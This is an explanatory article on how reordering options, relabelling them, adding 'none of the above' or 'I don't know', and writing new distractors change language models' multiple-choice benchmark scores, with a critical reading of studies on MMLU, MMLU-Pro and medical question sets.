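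Some distractors should also be marked true when each option is judged separately. For example, if the original question asks for the most likely diagnosis, a less likely one may still be reasonable. True/false conversion is therefore a fair test only for questions where every distractor is plainly false.

True/false versions of a question need to cover the distractors as well as the correct option. Zhou and colleagues tested models with shuffled options, emoji labels and true/false questions, but their true/false questions asked only about the correct option, so a model that always agrees would score 100%. Baichuan2-7b scored 88.5% on the true/false version of C-Eval, a Chinese benchmark, compared with 54.3% on the multiple-choice original. On MMLU, Vicuna-13b fell from 55.7% on the original to 28.3%. Changes this large probably have more to do with a tendency to agree or disagree than with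 knowledge.

### Changing the order

Reordering is the cleanest of these operations because it leaves the content, the number of options and the chance rate unchanged. Researchers still need to test more than one order to learn much from it. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the options, Llama2's average accuracy on MMLU fell by only one to three points. But the 7B version, which has seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), kept only 67% of its originally correct answers. The 13B version kept 75% and the 70B version 87%.

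Agreement across orders also gives some indication of which answers to trust. In the study by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT 3.5 gave the same answer in all four orders on 40% of the MedMCQA questions, and it was right on 85% of these. It was right on 43% of the questions where only three answers agreed, and on 14% of those where only two agreed. LLaMA2-13B did not follow this pattern on MMLU, where it was right on 63% of the questions with full agreement and 78% of those with three matching answers.

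A tester can put the correct answer in the same position in every question, then repeat the test for each position. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) did this on MMLU with 11 open models in *When Benchmarks are Targets*. Llama2-7b scored lowest on the original test, at 41.8%. When the correct answer was always A, it scored 66.4% and came first, just ahead of Yi-34b. Its score fell to 23.4% when the correct answer was always D. This method clearly exposes a position preference, but in any single run the preference can look like knowledge. Averaged over the four positions, Llama2-7b scored 39.1% and Yi-34b 73.3%, which restores their original order.

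Random shuffling can also change model rankings. Alzahrani and colleagues edited three MMLU subjects by hand to remove options that refer to one another, then shuffled the remaining options. Yi-6b fell from third place to ninth as its accuracy dropped from 41.3% to 33.0%, while Llama2-13b-chat rose from ninth to fifth. Yi-6b's fall is large enough to take seriously, but some of the smaller changes in rank could easily be due to chance, because the three subjects have only about 300 questions in total and several of the models were within a point or two of each other.

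Larger tests on somewhat newer models still show that option order affects accuracy. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) describes an NVIDIA framework that moves the correct answer through every position. In tests of nine open models on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, accuracy varied by 4 to 13.5 points depending on the order. Llama-3.1 405B could look almost level with the 70B version, at 70.5% and 69.5%, or well ahead of it, at 75% and 63%.

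Nalbandyan and colleagues also measured how much answers change when the options stay in place. They kept the questions and prompts fixed and ran each model five times with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Even Llama-3.1 405B gave the same answer in all five runs on only 73.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions, and Llama-3.1 8B did so on 37.9%. Most models' accuracy changed little between runs, because the number of answers that became correct nearly equalled the number that became incorrect.

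Option order affects stronger models less. In Ku's test, shuffling the options made almost no difference to GPT-5. This result comes from one model and one exam with short option lists, so order may still matter for GPT-5 on other tests. But results from 7B models in 2024 are a poor guide to how GPT-5 behaves.

### Labels and solved examples

Replacing A, B, C and D with other symbols while leaving the options in place shows whether a model depends on the letters. Zhou and colleagues found that emoji labels usually lowered accuracy more than shuffling the options did. Qwen-7b's accuracy on C-Eval fell from 59.9% to 24.3%, about what guessing would give. The model can hardly have lost its knowledge, so it must have had difficulty connecting the options to the symbols or producing the right symbol. The test may have added to this difficulty, because the models could write only one token and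 some emoji take several. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided this problem by using the label probabilities, and accuracy still fell for all 11 models with both symbol sets they tried.

Solved examples in the prompt create a less obvious problem. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) studies it with NonsenseQA, a benchmark of 1,000 questions made of random words. Each question has four options, also made of random words, and a program marked one of them as correct at random. Nobody can know the answers, so any score well above 25% must come from something other than knowledge.

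One experiment gave 13 open models five solved examples before each question, with the correct answer moved to the same position in the question and in the examples. If the answer to all five examples is B, a model can infer that the next answer is B too. Averaged over all the runs, including those in the original order, GPT-OSS-20b scored 95% on the nonsense questions, and its written reasoning referred explicitly to the earlier answers. The lowest average for any model was 40%.

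The original order should have been a control, but the results for it conflict. Nowak and colleagues write that all the models scored around 25%, but their detailed figures range from 34% to 99%. If the detailed figures are right, the models were using some clue besides the moved answers.

The same clue can inflate scores on real benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, Nemotron-3-Nano scored 63.9% in the original order and up to 94.4% when the answers moved in both the question and the examples. Much of that 30-point difference probably came from the model copying a pattern rather than from sensitivity to order. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Nowak and colleagues moved the answers to the test questions but not those in the examples. Each model's best and worst runs then differed by 3 to 12 points. That is a fairer estimate of the effect of order, although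 it includes some randomness between runs.

Nowak and colleagues' remedy is to put a dash instead of a letter in front of every option and ask the model to write out its answer in full. A second, smaller model then finds the option closest in meaning. On NonsenseQA this brought most models much nearer to 25%, but GPT-OSS-20b still averaged 54%. Across five real benchmarks, the variance in accuracy between answer positions fell to about a third of its previous level, but there was almost no average improvement on the ten-option MMLU-Pro. When they tested the two changes separately on NonsenseQA, writing out the answer made more difference than removing the letters.

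## Adding "none of the above" or putting it in place of the correct answer

"None of the above" (NOTA) is the easiest option to add to a question. The tester doesn't have to invent a plausible wrong answer, and if the question has one definite answer, a program can use the answer key to determine whether NOTA is correct.

In the planet question, "none of the above" can replace a wrong option, which leaves Jupiter as the correct answer, or it can replace Jupiter, which makes "none of the above" correct. Models handle the first change fairly well but often fail the second, and researchers disagree about why.

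### Both edits on the same questions

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) made both edits to the same MMLU questions. In one version, "none of the above" replaced a randomly chosen wrong option, and in the other it replaced the correct answer. They tested 28 models with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

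| Model | Original | NOTA replaces a distractor | NOTA replaces the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4 | 86.2 | 59.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8 | 85.2 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2 | 82.8 | 48.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2 | 76.0 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 | 61.1 | 31.2 |
| Average of all 28 | 73.8 | 67.4 | 35.0 |

All 28 models did worse after the first edit, by six points on average. A model that always ignored "none of the above" (NOTA) should have done slightly better, because the edit removed one wrong answer. The models probably chose NOTA on some questions where the right answer was still listed. So they don't avoid NOTA altogether, but they choose it much too rarely when it's correct.

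The first edit is also a control for the second, because both put "none of the above" into a four-option list. Its presence alone can explain only about 6 of the 39 points that the models lost when it replaced the correct answer, so most of the loss has to do with the correct answer being missing.

A model that always chose NOTA would average 50% over the two versions, almost the same as the 28 real models' 51%. It's better to give credit for an item only if the model gets both versions right, since such a model would then score zero.

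### Replacing the key throughout a benchmark

Sánchez Salido and colleagues made only the second edit, but applied it to nearly all of MMLU. They also used UNED-Access 2024, a private set of 1,003 university-entrance questions in 11 subjects. MMLU is in English and UNED-Access is in Spanish, and they had a professional translation of each into the other language.

The researchers used a script to remove questions whose options contained phrases such as "none of the above" and "all of the above". This left 13,470 MMLU questions in English and 13,449 in Spanish, with 13,346 appearing in both. In UNED-Access, almost every psychology question already had "None of the other answers" as its fourth option. The researchers deleted that option where it was wrong and dropped the question where it was right, which left 950 questions. They still used all 1,003 for the original scores, so the before and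 after scores on this set are based on slightly different questions.

The prompt instructed the model to answer "only with the letter of the correct answer", and each reply began with the prefilled text "Letter of the correct answer:". Most of the 16 models therefore had no chance to work through the options. The exceptions were o3-mini and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason before they answer.

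The researchers report relative losses. If accuracy falls from *a* to *b*, the relative loss is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, so a fall of 12 percentage points from 0.72 to 0.60 is a relative loss of 17%. The average relative loss was 57% on MMLU and 50% on UNED-Access. The table shows results for seven of the models on the English versions.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, NOTA | Loss | UNED-Access, original | UNED-Access, NOTA | Loss |
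|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.72 | 0.60 | 17% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 10% |
| o3-mini | 0.89 | 0.65 | 27% | 0.92 | 0.77 | 16% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.40 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.58 | 31% | 0.85 | 0.69 | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.86 | 0.40 | 53% | 0.87 | 0.53 | 39% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.78 | 0.30 | 62% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 45% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.66 | 0.09 | 86% | 0.72 | 0.14 | 81% |

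Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 points higher than DeepSeek-R1-70B on the original MMLU questions but 20 points lower on the altered ones. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-R1-70B reasons better and that Claude relies more on memory.

Relative loss is a poor basis for that conclusion, because a low original score can't fall as far before it reaches chance. Llama-2-7B has the third-smallest loss on MMLU, but only because it started near the chance rate of 0.25. The edit reduced its score from 15 points above chance to 4 points above.

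DeepSeek-R1-70B's original score also looks too low. On elementary mathematics, its chance-adjusted score rose from 0.21 to 0.64 when NOTA replaced the key, which corresponds to a rise in accuracy from about 41% to 73%. Removing the right answer can't have improved the model's arithmetic, so something else must have lowered its original score, perhaps the requirement to answer with a single letter or the program that extracted the letter from its reply. If the same thing happened in other subjects, the small overall loss is weak evidence of how well the model reasons.

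### Did the models remember the questions?

Sánchez Salido and colleagues also treat the losses in accuracy as evidence of contamination, meaning that the models saw the test questions during training. A model that relies on remembered answers should lose more accuracy on public questions than on private ones, and more in the questions' original language than in translation. They report both patterns in their abstract.

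Their own averages support only the comparison between public and private questions:

| Benchmark | Average loss in the original language | Average loss in translation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (public) | 56.85% (English) | 58.43% (Spanish) |
| UNED-Access 2024 (private) | 49.78% (Spanish) | 50.16% (English) |

On both benchmarks the loss was slightly larger in translation, the opposite of what they predicted. The results for individual models don't support the prediction either. On MMLU, eight models lost more in the original language and eight in translation. On UNED-Access, six lost more in the original and ten in translation. These results suggest that translation made no clear difference.

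The gap of about seven points between the public and private sets may have other causes. Some UNED-Access questions have only three options, so a test-taker has to reject two answers instead of three before choosing NOTA. The sets also cover different subjects, and MMLU may contain more questions that ask for the best answer, where NOTA isn't clearly right. A better test would use new questions written to match the MMLU ones in subject, format and difficulty.

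### Invalid questions

Some models may have lost points on questions where "none of the above" wasn't the right answer. Sánchez Salido and colleagues kept about 95% of MMLU, including questions that ask for the best answer. On those questions, one of the remaining options can still be the best after "none of the above" replaces the original answer.

Stricter checks remove far more questions. A clinician reviewed the 100 MedQA questions that Bedi and colleagues had altered and kept only 68. Tam and colleagues wrote rules for when NOTA can replace the correct answer and had GPT-4o apply them to MMLU. On average, GPT-4o accepted 73% of the questions in science and technology subjects, 57% in the humanities and 50% in the social sciences. For example, the rules exclude a question about an unborn vertebrate because, with the correct answer "a fetus" removed, "an embryo", the stage just before,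 would become a tempting answer.

Screening by GPT-4o isn't very reliable. It agreed with human judgement 72.4% of the time on a sample of 200 questions. Tam and colleagues call this strong agreement and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, but at least one figure must be wrong, because kappa corrects raw agreement for chance and so can't be higher than it. If 72.4% is right, their test set probably still contains a fair number of invalid questions.

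The losses persisted after the clinician's review. Of the 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1 got 63 right in the original form and 57 with NOTA. For o3-mini the counts were 65 and 54, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60 and 42. Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B each lost between 23 and 26 questions. (In their text, Bedi and colleagues assign some of these losses to different models, but the counts in their table add up.)

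Invalid questions therefore can't explain why GPT-4o fell from 58 correct answers to 33, unless the clinician misjudged a large part of the set. The evidence for DeepSeek-R1's decline is weaker, because its score fell by only six questions and a second clinician might have rejected a few of them.

### Too little room to reason

Rejecting three options takes more steps than recognizing one, so a prompt that lets the model answer only with a letter might put it at a disadvantage on NOTA variants. The cleanest test would be to give the same model the same questions with and without written reasoning.

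Both large MMLU studies tested three of the same open models, which allows a rougher comparison. Sánchez Salido and colleagues had models answer with only a letter and hardly screened the questions, while Tam and colleagues asked for reasoning and screened the questions more strictly.

| Model | Letter only: original, NOTA | Relative loss | With reasoning: original, NOTA | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
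| Llama-3-8B | 0.64, 0.26 | 59% | 0.70, 0.31 | 55% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.68, 0.29 | 57% | 0.74, 0.33 | 55% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.75, 0.32 | 57% | 0.84, 0.45 | 47% |

The loss shrank by only 2 to 10 percentage points in the second study, even though both conditions had improved. It should have shrunk much more if the letter-only prompt or the invalid questions had caused most of it. However, these models are older and fairly small, and may not reason well enough to benefit.

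Training a model to reason seems to help more than prompting it to reason. Bedi and colleagues asked all six of their models to think step by step. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost 9 and 16 points, while the other four lost at least 26.

### Recall without reasoning

Sánchez Salido and colleagues argue that a model can't answer a NOTA variant from memory, since the words "None of the other answers" have no connection with the question. But a model that remembers "Jupiter" from a published copy of the planet item can choose correctly just by noticing that Jupiter isn't on the list. Neither success nor failure on the variant establishes whether the model memorized the original item.

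The size of the drop varied by subject. On the English version of UNED-Access, o3-mini's chance-adjusted score in mathematics was 0.98 both before and after the edit. In literature it fell from 0.65 to 0.05, barely better than guessing. Tam and colleagues found a similar pattern across their 28 models, with average drops of 18% in college mathematics and 20% in high-school mathematics, compared with 66% in business ethics.

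In mathematics, a model can calculate the answer and choose NOTA if it isn't among the options. It can't calculate the answer to a literature question. A model that only half-remembers who wrote a poem may be able to rank four poets by plausibility, yet not be sure enough to reject the three that remain when NOTA replaces the correct one. Choosing one of those three would reflect partial knowledge rather than pure recall or a failure to reason. Business ethics also has more questions where one of the remaining options is defensible, so invalid items probably add to the difference.

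A tester can separate these cases by first asking the question without options. If a model answers "Jupiter" and then chooses Saturn when Jupiter is missing from the list, it could produce the answer but failed to use it. If it can't produce the answer without options, it probably got the original question right by recognizing the correct option or eliminating the others.

### Choosing the least incorrect option

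The losses also fit Wang and colleagues' suggestion that models pick the most correct option without treating the others as wrong. If Jupiter is removed, such a model would choose Saturn, the next option in its ranking.

In the first draft of *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), LLaMA2-13B fell from 74.4% to 3.5% on MMLU when "none of the above" replaced the correct answer and the prompt contained five solved examples. But that test included questions whose answers the model may have guessed. The revised version improved the design by giving each of seven models only the questions it had answered correctly in every order of the options.

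With NOTA in place of the correct answer and no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o got 60.3% of its MMLU questions right, GPT-4o mini 43.6% and LLaMA 3 70B 22.6%. Each model had started from 100% on its own set of questions over several answer orders, so lucky guesses and position preferences can't explain much of the drop. Evidently, a model that answers a question correctly in several orders may still fail to notice when the right answer is missing.

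In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with meaningless tokens instead of NOTA and told the models that they could reply "no answer" if no option was correct. GPT-4o did so on about 60% of the questions and GPT-4o mini on about 33%. On the rest, they still picked one of the options. Avoiding the phrase "none of the above" can't explain those picks, because the phrase wasn't there. The result fits the idea that models pick the best option available even when none is correct.

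Their other evidence is weaker. In the revised version, their true/false comparison covers four open models. LLaMA 3 8B's average confidence in the most tempting wrong option was 99.4% of its average confidence in the right one. But by their description, the figure for wrong options includes only cases where the model mistakenly accepted the option. Leaving out the options it rejected makes right and wrong options look more alike than they are.

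They also went back to questions that the models had got wrong and asked for every option that might be correct. The models included the right answer in 79% to 94% of cases. This result means little unless we know how many options the models selected, because a model that selected all of them would reach 100%.

A more direct test is to record the probability that the model gives to each original option for every item, then replace the key with NOTA. If the model works by ranking, it should now choose its original second choice. If its wrong answers are spread over all the distractors, it is more likely to be guessing.

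Wang and colleagues suspect that training causes the problem, since most text states what is true, not what is false. In the first draft of their paper, they tested this by training Baichuan2-7B on medical statements. The model scored 33% on true/false questions after training on correct statements alone, and 80% when the training also included examples built from wrong options. However, these examples came from the same questions as the test, so the model trained on them had practically been told which options to reject. The experiment shows that a model can learn that particular answers are wrong, but not that it learned to judge new ones.

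### Expecting "none of the above" to be wrong

Exam writers often use NOTA as a filler, and Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned that it's rarely correct. They point to scores far below chance, such as GPT-3.5-turbo's 9%. But the previous explanation could also account for those scores, since a model that always picks the most plausible planet will score close to zero when the answer is NOTA.

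Changing the wording of the option is a better test because it doesn't change the logic of the question. Tam and colleagues tried four phrases with three small models. Average accuracy was 37% with "None of the above" and 24% with "Answer not found". Llama 8B, the smallest model, scored 32% and 13%. A model that had rejected the other options should choose this one whichever phrase was used, so part of the drop in accuracy depends on how familiar or natural the phrase sounds.

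Solved examples in the prompt can also affect how likely a model is to choose NOTA. When Wang and colleagues added examples in which NOTA was the correct answer, accuracy on the altered MMLU questions rose from 24% to 49% for GPT-3.5 and from 60% to 69% for GPT-4o, but fell for LLaMA2-13B. Some of the improvement may come from copying, since Nowak and colleagues found, using nonsense questions, that models can pick up an answer pattern from solved examples. The tester should therefore also include examples where NOTA is wrong.

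The best evidence comes from Tam and colleagues, who further trained Llama 3 8B on questions in three forms: unchanged, with NOTA as the correct answer, and with NOTA as a wrong answer. One of their methods, direct preference optimization, trains the model on pairs of good and bad responses to make the good ones more likely. The table compares the percentage accuracy of the model trained this way with that of a version trained without any NOTA options.

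| Test | Questions | Trained without NOTA | Trained with NOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Original | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| MMLU | NOTA replaces the key | 28.5 | 57.7 |
| MMLU | NOTA replaces a distractor | 64.1 | 54.7 |
| GPQA | Original | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| GPQA | NOTA replaces the key | 18.2 | 38.9 |
| GPQA | NOTA replaces a distractor | 39.0 | 30.0 |

The model's accuracy on the original MMLU questions hardly changed, so it didn't gain much subject knowledge. But it got twice as many questions right when "none of the above" (NOTA) was the correct answer. Much of its earlier drop in accuracy must therefore have come from not choosing NOTA when it should have.

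The training made the model more willing to choose NOTA in general, not just when it was correct, since accuracy fell by nine points when NOTA was a distractor. This is clearest on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model answered few of the original questions correctly before or after training, but after training it did better on the versions without the right answer.

Together, the experiments support ranking and a reluctance to choose NOTA more than they support memorization. The first two explanations are hard to separate, because a model that ranks the options has to place NOTA somewhere in the ranking, and its training influences how high. The losses look larger in studies that don't screen out invalid questions.

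### How students respond

People also do worse when NOTA is correct. Tam and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by DiBattista, Sinnige-Egger and Fortuna in which students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418, a loss of about 20 percentage points, or 32% of the original score. The 28 models lost 39 points, or 53%, while DeepSeek-V3 lost 25 points, or 28%. The students and models answered different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the best models of early 2025 seem to have had about as much trouble as students.

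Tam and colleagues mention a similar finding about eyewitnesses, who tend to pick someone from a line-up even when they should pick nobody.

Education researchers have also asked whether NOTA makes a test better or worse at telling strong students from weak ones. One common measure is the discrimination index:

*D* = (*U* − *L*)/*N*

The tester takes the top 27% and the bottom 27% of test-takers by total score. *U* is the number in the top group who answer the question correctly, *L* is the number in the bottom group who do, and *N* is the size of one group. If all ten students in the top group and four of the ten in the bottom group get a question right, *D* is (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6.

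A 1990 study by Rich and Johanson, which Tam and colleagues summarize, found almost the same index for questions without NOTA (0.584) and with it (0.581). NOTA was the correct answer in half of the questions that included it. For the language models, making NOTA the correct answer increased the index in every group of subjects, for instance from 0.374 to 0.469 in science and technology. This change therefore helps separate models that all score around 90% on the original questions. But the differences may partly reflect how willing each model is to choose NOTA, which most people don't want a benchmark to measure.

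Other research on students suggests that "none of the above" can interfere with learning, because the student reads several wrong answers and never sees the correct one. This concern doesn't apply to a benchmark, because the model doesn't learn from the test.

### Newer models on medical questions

The models in these studies date from early 2025 or before. Cocchieri and colleagues tested somewhat newer ones in ReMedQA, where one version of each medical question has "None of the provided options" in place of the correct answer. On that version, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B scored between 60% and 65%, Gemini-2.5-Flash between 50% and 56%, and MedGemma-4B, a small model specialized in medicine, only about 6%. The first three models scored above 80% on every other version.

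The results for the three larger models are hard to interpret because nobody checked whether NOTA was the right answer to each question. Cocchieri and colleagues removed questions that make no sense without their options, but these were only 14 of the 1,273 MedQA questions. The clinician who worked with Bedi and colleagues rejected 32 of 100 questions from the same benchmark. If a similar share of ReMedQA's NOTA variants is invalid, a doctor who answered every question correctly could score as low as 68% by the answer key. GPT-5-mini's score isn't far below that, so it may greatly understate the model's ability to reject wrong options. MedGemma-4B's 6% is too low for invalid questions to be the main cause.

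Running the newer models on the 68 questions that the clinician approved would take little work and would settle much of this. The set is small, but a drop of 25 points would still be easy to see.

### "I don't know" as an option

An "I don't know" option resembles NOTA but means something different. A test-taker who chooses NOTA in the planet item claims that none of the listed planets is the largest, which is either true or false. Someone who chooses "I don't know" makes no claim about planets. The option measures *abstention*, the willingness to give no answer when unsure.

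Adding an "I don't know" option leaves Jupiter as the correct answer. A model that moves from Saturn to "I don't know" has avoided an error, while one that moves from Jupiter to "I don't know" has lost a mark without contradicting itself. Counting every change of answer as an inconsistency would treat both the same as a switch from Jupiter to Mars. It's more useful to record how often the model chooses something other than "I don't know", how often those answers are correct, and whether they agree with one another.

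The scoring rule determines when abstaining makes sense. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. A model that thinks its best answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points from giving it. This is above zero only if

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold *c* is 0 and the model should always guess. Ordinary accuracy has no such penalty, so a model that never abstains isn't necessarily overconfident. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it's more than 50% sure. The prompt should state the penalty, because otherwise two equally knowledgeable models may assume different penalties and abstain at different rates.

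Wang and colleagues allowed a "no answer" reply, which is closer to NOTA than to "I don't know" because their prompt reserved it for questions with no correct option. They report how often models used it when the correct answer was missing, so a model that always replied "no answer" would have scored 100%. To avoid the same problem with "I don't know", the tester should offer it both on questions the model answers reliably and on ones it gets wrong, and check that the model abstains mainly on the latter.

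A list can also contain both NOTA and "I don't know", because with NOTA alone the tester can't tell a confident rejection of the other options from a doubtful one. A model that chooses NOTA when Jupiter is missing has rejected the other planets, while one that chooses "I don't know" may be unable to rule out Saturn.

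## Writing new wrong answers and extra right ones

"None of the above" fits almost any question because it has no subject matter. Any other new option has to be written to suit a particular question, and the writer can make mistakes.

### What a good distractor has to do

A distractor has to be wrong, or the item has two right answers. It has to look right to someone who lacks the knowledge being tested, because an option nobody would choose doesn't help test it. It also has to match the key in form, so that its length, grammar or style doesn't give the key away. In the planet item, Uranus would meet all three requirements. "The Sun" would fail the second, since anyone who reads the word "planet" can rule it out.

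The most tempting wrong answers are close to the truth, so a writer who tries to make a wrong answer tempting will sometimes write a correct answer by accident.

Writing tempting distractors is hard even when an item needs only three. Tarrant and colleagues studied nursing examinations and found that nearly half of the distractors were ineffective by the standard they applied. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) cites two works of educational research, Rodriguez (2005) and Gierl and colleagues (2017), as warnings against assuming that more options make a better test.

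A tester can also measure how tempting a distractor is by counting how often models choose it. Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues did this in *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), using 896 questions about videos of young children and their caregivers. Each question had one distractor from a human expert and two from Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that processes images and text. If all three were equally tempting, each would attract a third of the wrong answers. Across 17 models, the human distractor attracted 22.1%, and the generated ones averaged 39.0% each.

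By this measure, the model wrote more tempting distractors than the experts did. But a distractor that is correct will also attract many answers, and Huynh and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't establish that every distractor is wrong.

### Where new distractors come from

The easiest source of wrong answers is other questions. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) describes converting open questions to multiple choice by using the answers to other questions in the same benchmark as distractors. One question asks for a European country, and none of its borrowed distractors is a place. The researchers worried that models would reject such options without knowing the answer, so they also had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters write plausible ones.

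Borrowing options from other questions works better if the tester chooses those questions carefully. Bayram added five options to each of 12,000 five-option Turkish questions. A program searched the same subject section for questions on the same topic or with similar wording, and a language model picked five of their options. The model couldn't write or edit text, so every added option can be traced to its source. However, an option that was wrong for its original question can be correct for the new one.

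Changing a number or a name in the correct answer produces distractors that match it in form. The prompt used to generate options for MMLU-Pro, a ten-option benchmark, includes an example question about the structure of the United Nations Security Council. The correct answer is five permanent members with veto power and ten rotating members without it. One new distractor has seven permanent and eight rotating members, and another gives the veto to the rotating members instead.

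Wrong options close to the correct number help detect small errors. On a chemistry question in MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o got a molecular weight wrong, calculated 0.449 instead of 0.384, and found 0.45 among the options. On a question about a lens in water, it calculated 26.5 inches, which wasn't an option. The missing value was a sign of an error, but GPT-4o chose the nearest option, 25.2, when the answer was 35.2. Rounding can also turn a correct calculation into a wrong answer when options are close. The chemistry question lists both 0.38 and 0.40, and someone who rounds 0.384 to one significant figure gets 0.4.

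A third method is to take a mistake that people are known to make and work out the answer it leads to. This takes more thought, but when a model picks that wrong answer, the tester learns something about what went wrong.

Prompting a language model is now the most convenient method. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) gives a model the question and its correct answer and asks for a certain number of "good distractors". Distractors from different models resembled one another, especially those from the Qwen family, but differed from those written by people. Combining several models' distractors therefore adds less variety than one might expect.

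### A numerical item built from mistakes

MMLU-Pro includes a physics question about the angular magnification of a telescope whose two converging lenses are 100 cm apart and whose eyepiece has a focal length of 20 cm. The two focal lengths add up to the distance between the lenses, so the front lens has a focal length of 80 cm. The magnification is the front lens's focal length divided by the eyepiece's, or 80/20 = 4.

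Each distractor below comes from one specific mistake.

| Option | Calculation | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | (100 − 20)/20 | None |
| 5 | 100/20 | Takes the distance between the lenses as the front focal length |
| 6 | (100 + 20)/20 | Adds the eyepiece's focal length instead of subtracting it |
| 0.25 | 20/80 | Divides the wrong way round |
| 80 | 100 − 20 | Stops after finding the front focal length |

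If a model chooses 5 on this item and makes the same mistake on similar ones, the tester has found a specific misunderstanding. The tester would learn much less if the model chose 37.

Now suppose a program makes new versions of the item by changing the numbers. With lenses 40 cm apart and the same eyepiece, the front lens has a focal length of 20 cm and the magnification is 20/20 = 1. Dividing the wrong way round also gives 1, so this distractor is now correct. The program has to recalculate every distractor for each set of numbers and reject any that equals the key.

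An equality check won't catch every case. A writer might add −4 as a wrong answer with a sign error, but many physics textbooks give this kind of telescope a negative magnification because the image is upside down, which makes −4 correct and 4 wrong.

The actual MMLU-Pro distractors are 5, 6, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50. The first two match mistakes in the table, and 20 is the eyepiece's focal length copied from the question. No obvious mistake leads to the other six, which are all multiples of five. A language model had to add six options to each four-option question, so these may well be the added ones. They are certainly wrong, but someone who makes a typical mistake in optics has little reason to choose them.

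### How MMLU-Pro went from four options to ten

By 2024 the best models all scored around 86% to 87% on MMLU. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) created *MMLU-Pro* to spread the scores out again. To remove easy questions, they tested eight small models on MMLU and dropped the 5,886 questions, out of 13,937, that more than four of the models answered correctly. They then added problems from a website of science and engineering exercises and from two other benchmarks, TheoremQA and SciBench. The final set has 12,032 questions, of which 6,810 come from MMLU.

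GPT-4-Turbo wrote the new options. For problems that had an answer but no options, it first wrote three distractors. It then expanded the questions from four options to ten when prompted for "six additional plausible but incorrect options".

In the first phase of the review, experts checked the marked answers and discarded unsuitable questions, such as those that needed a picture. In the second, Gemini-1.5-Pro flagged distractors that might be correct, and experts checked these and deleted the ones that were. Wang, Ma and colleagues use the term *false negative* for a correct option that is marked wrong in the answer key.

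The published prompt for this step only asks Gemini to answer the question, so Gemini probably flagged an option by choosing it over the marked answer. If so, an item with two correct options would pass the check whenever Gemini chose the marked one.

The review recorded 2,266 false negatives, 1,953 of them in the MMLU questions. It's unclear whether this figure counts options or questions, but questions fit the other numbers better. The 12,032 finished items average 9.47 options, so about 6,400 options are missing from a full set of ten each, far more than 2,266. The share of items with fewer than ten options is 17%, close to the 19% that 2,266 questions would make up. On this reading, nearly one question in five had at least one distractor that was actually correct, and the experts deleted about three options from each of those questions, perhaps some of them for other reasons.

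That fault rate is high for a strong model given a clear instruction, although it may differ for the later questions and models. It also includes only the faults that the reviewers found.

Scores fell sharply. The table compares accuracy in percent when the models reasoned before answering.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 72.6 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.5 | 63.7 | 22.8 |
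| Phi-3-medium | 79.4 | 55.7 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.7 | 35.4 | 27.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 62.4 | 33.7 | 28.7 |

MMLU-Pro separated the models better than MMLU. GPT-4o was about two points ahead of GPT-4-Turbo on MMLU and nine points ahead on MMLU-Pro. Scores also depended less on prompt wording. Across 24 prompts, they typically varied by 4 to 5 points on MMLU and about 2 on MMLU-Pro.

### More options or harder questions?

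MMLU-Pro changed both the questions and the number of options, so the table can't show how much each contributed to the drop in scores. Fewer lucky guesses explain only a little of it. If the chance of guessing correctly fell from 25% to about 11%, the earlier adjustment for guessing would reduce Gemma-7B's loss from 29 points to 24 and leave GPT-4o's at about 16.

The 6,810 questions from MMLU make it possible to separate the causes. Let *a*₁ be a model's accuracy on all of MMLU, *a*₂ its accuracy on the retained questions with their original four options, *a*₃ its accuracy on those same questions with the expanded list, and *a*₄ its accuracy on all of MMLU-Pro. Then

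*a*₁ − *a*₄ = (*a*₁ − *a*₂) + (*a*₂ − *a*₃) + (*a*₃ − *a*₄)

The first bracket is the effect of removing easy questions, the second of adding options, and the third of adding new questions. Wang, Ma and colleagues report only *a*₁ and *a*₄.

Reasoning before answering raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 1.5 points on MMLU and by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro, which is indirect evidence that the questions matter. Longer lists of options could account for some of the difference, because they give a model more to compare, but the added science problems also require calculations that most MMLU questions don't.

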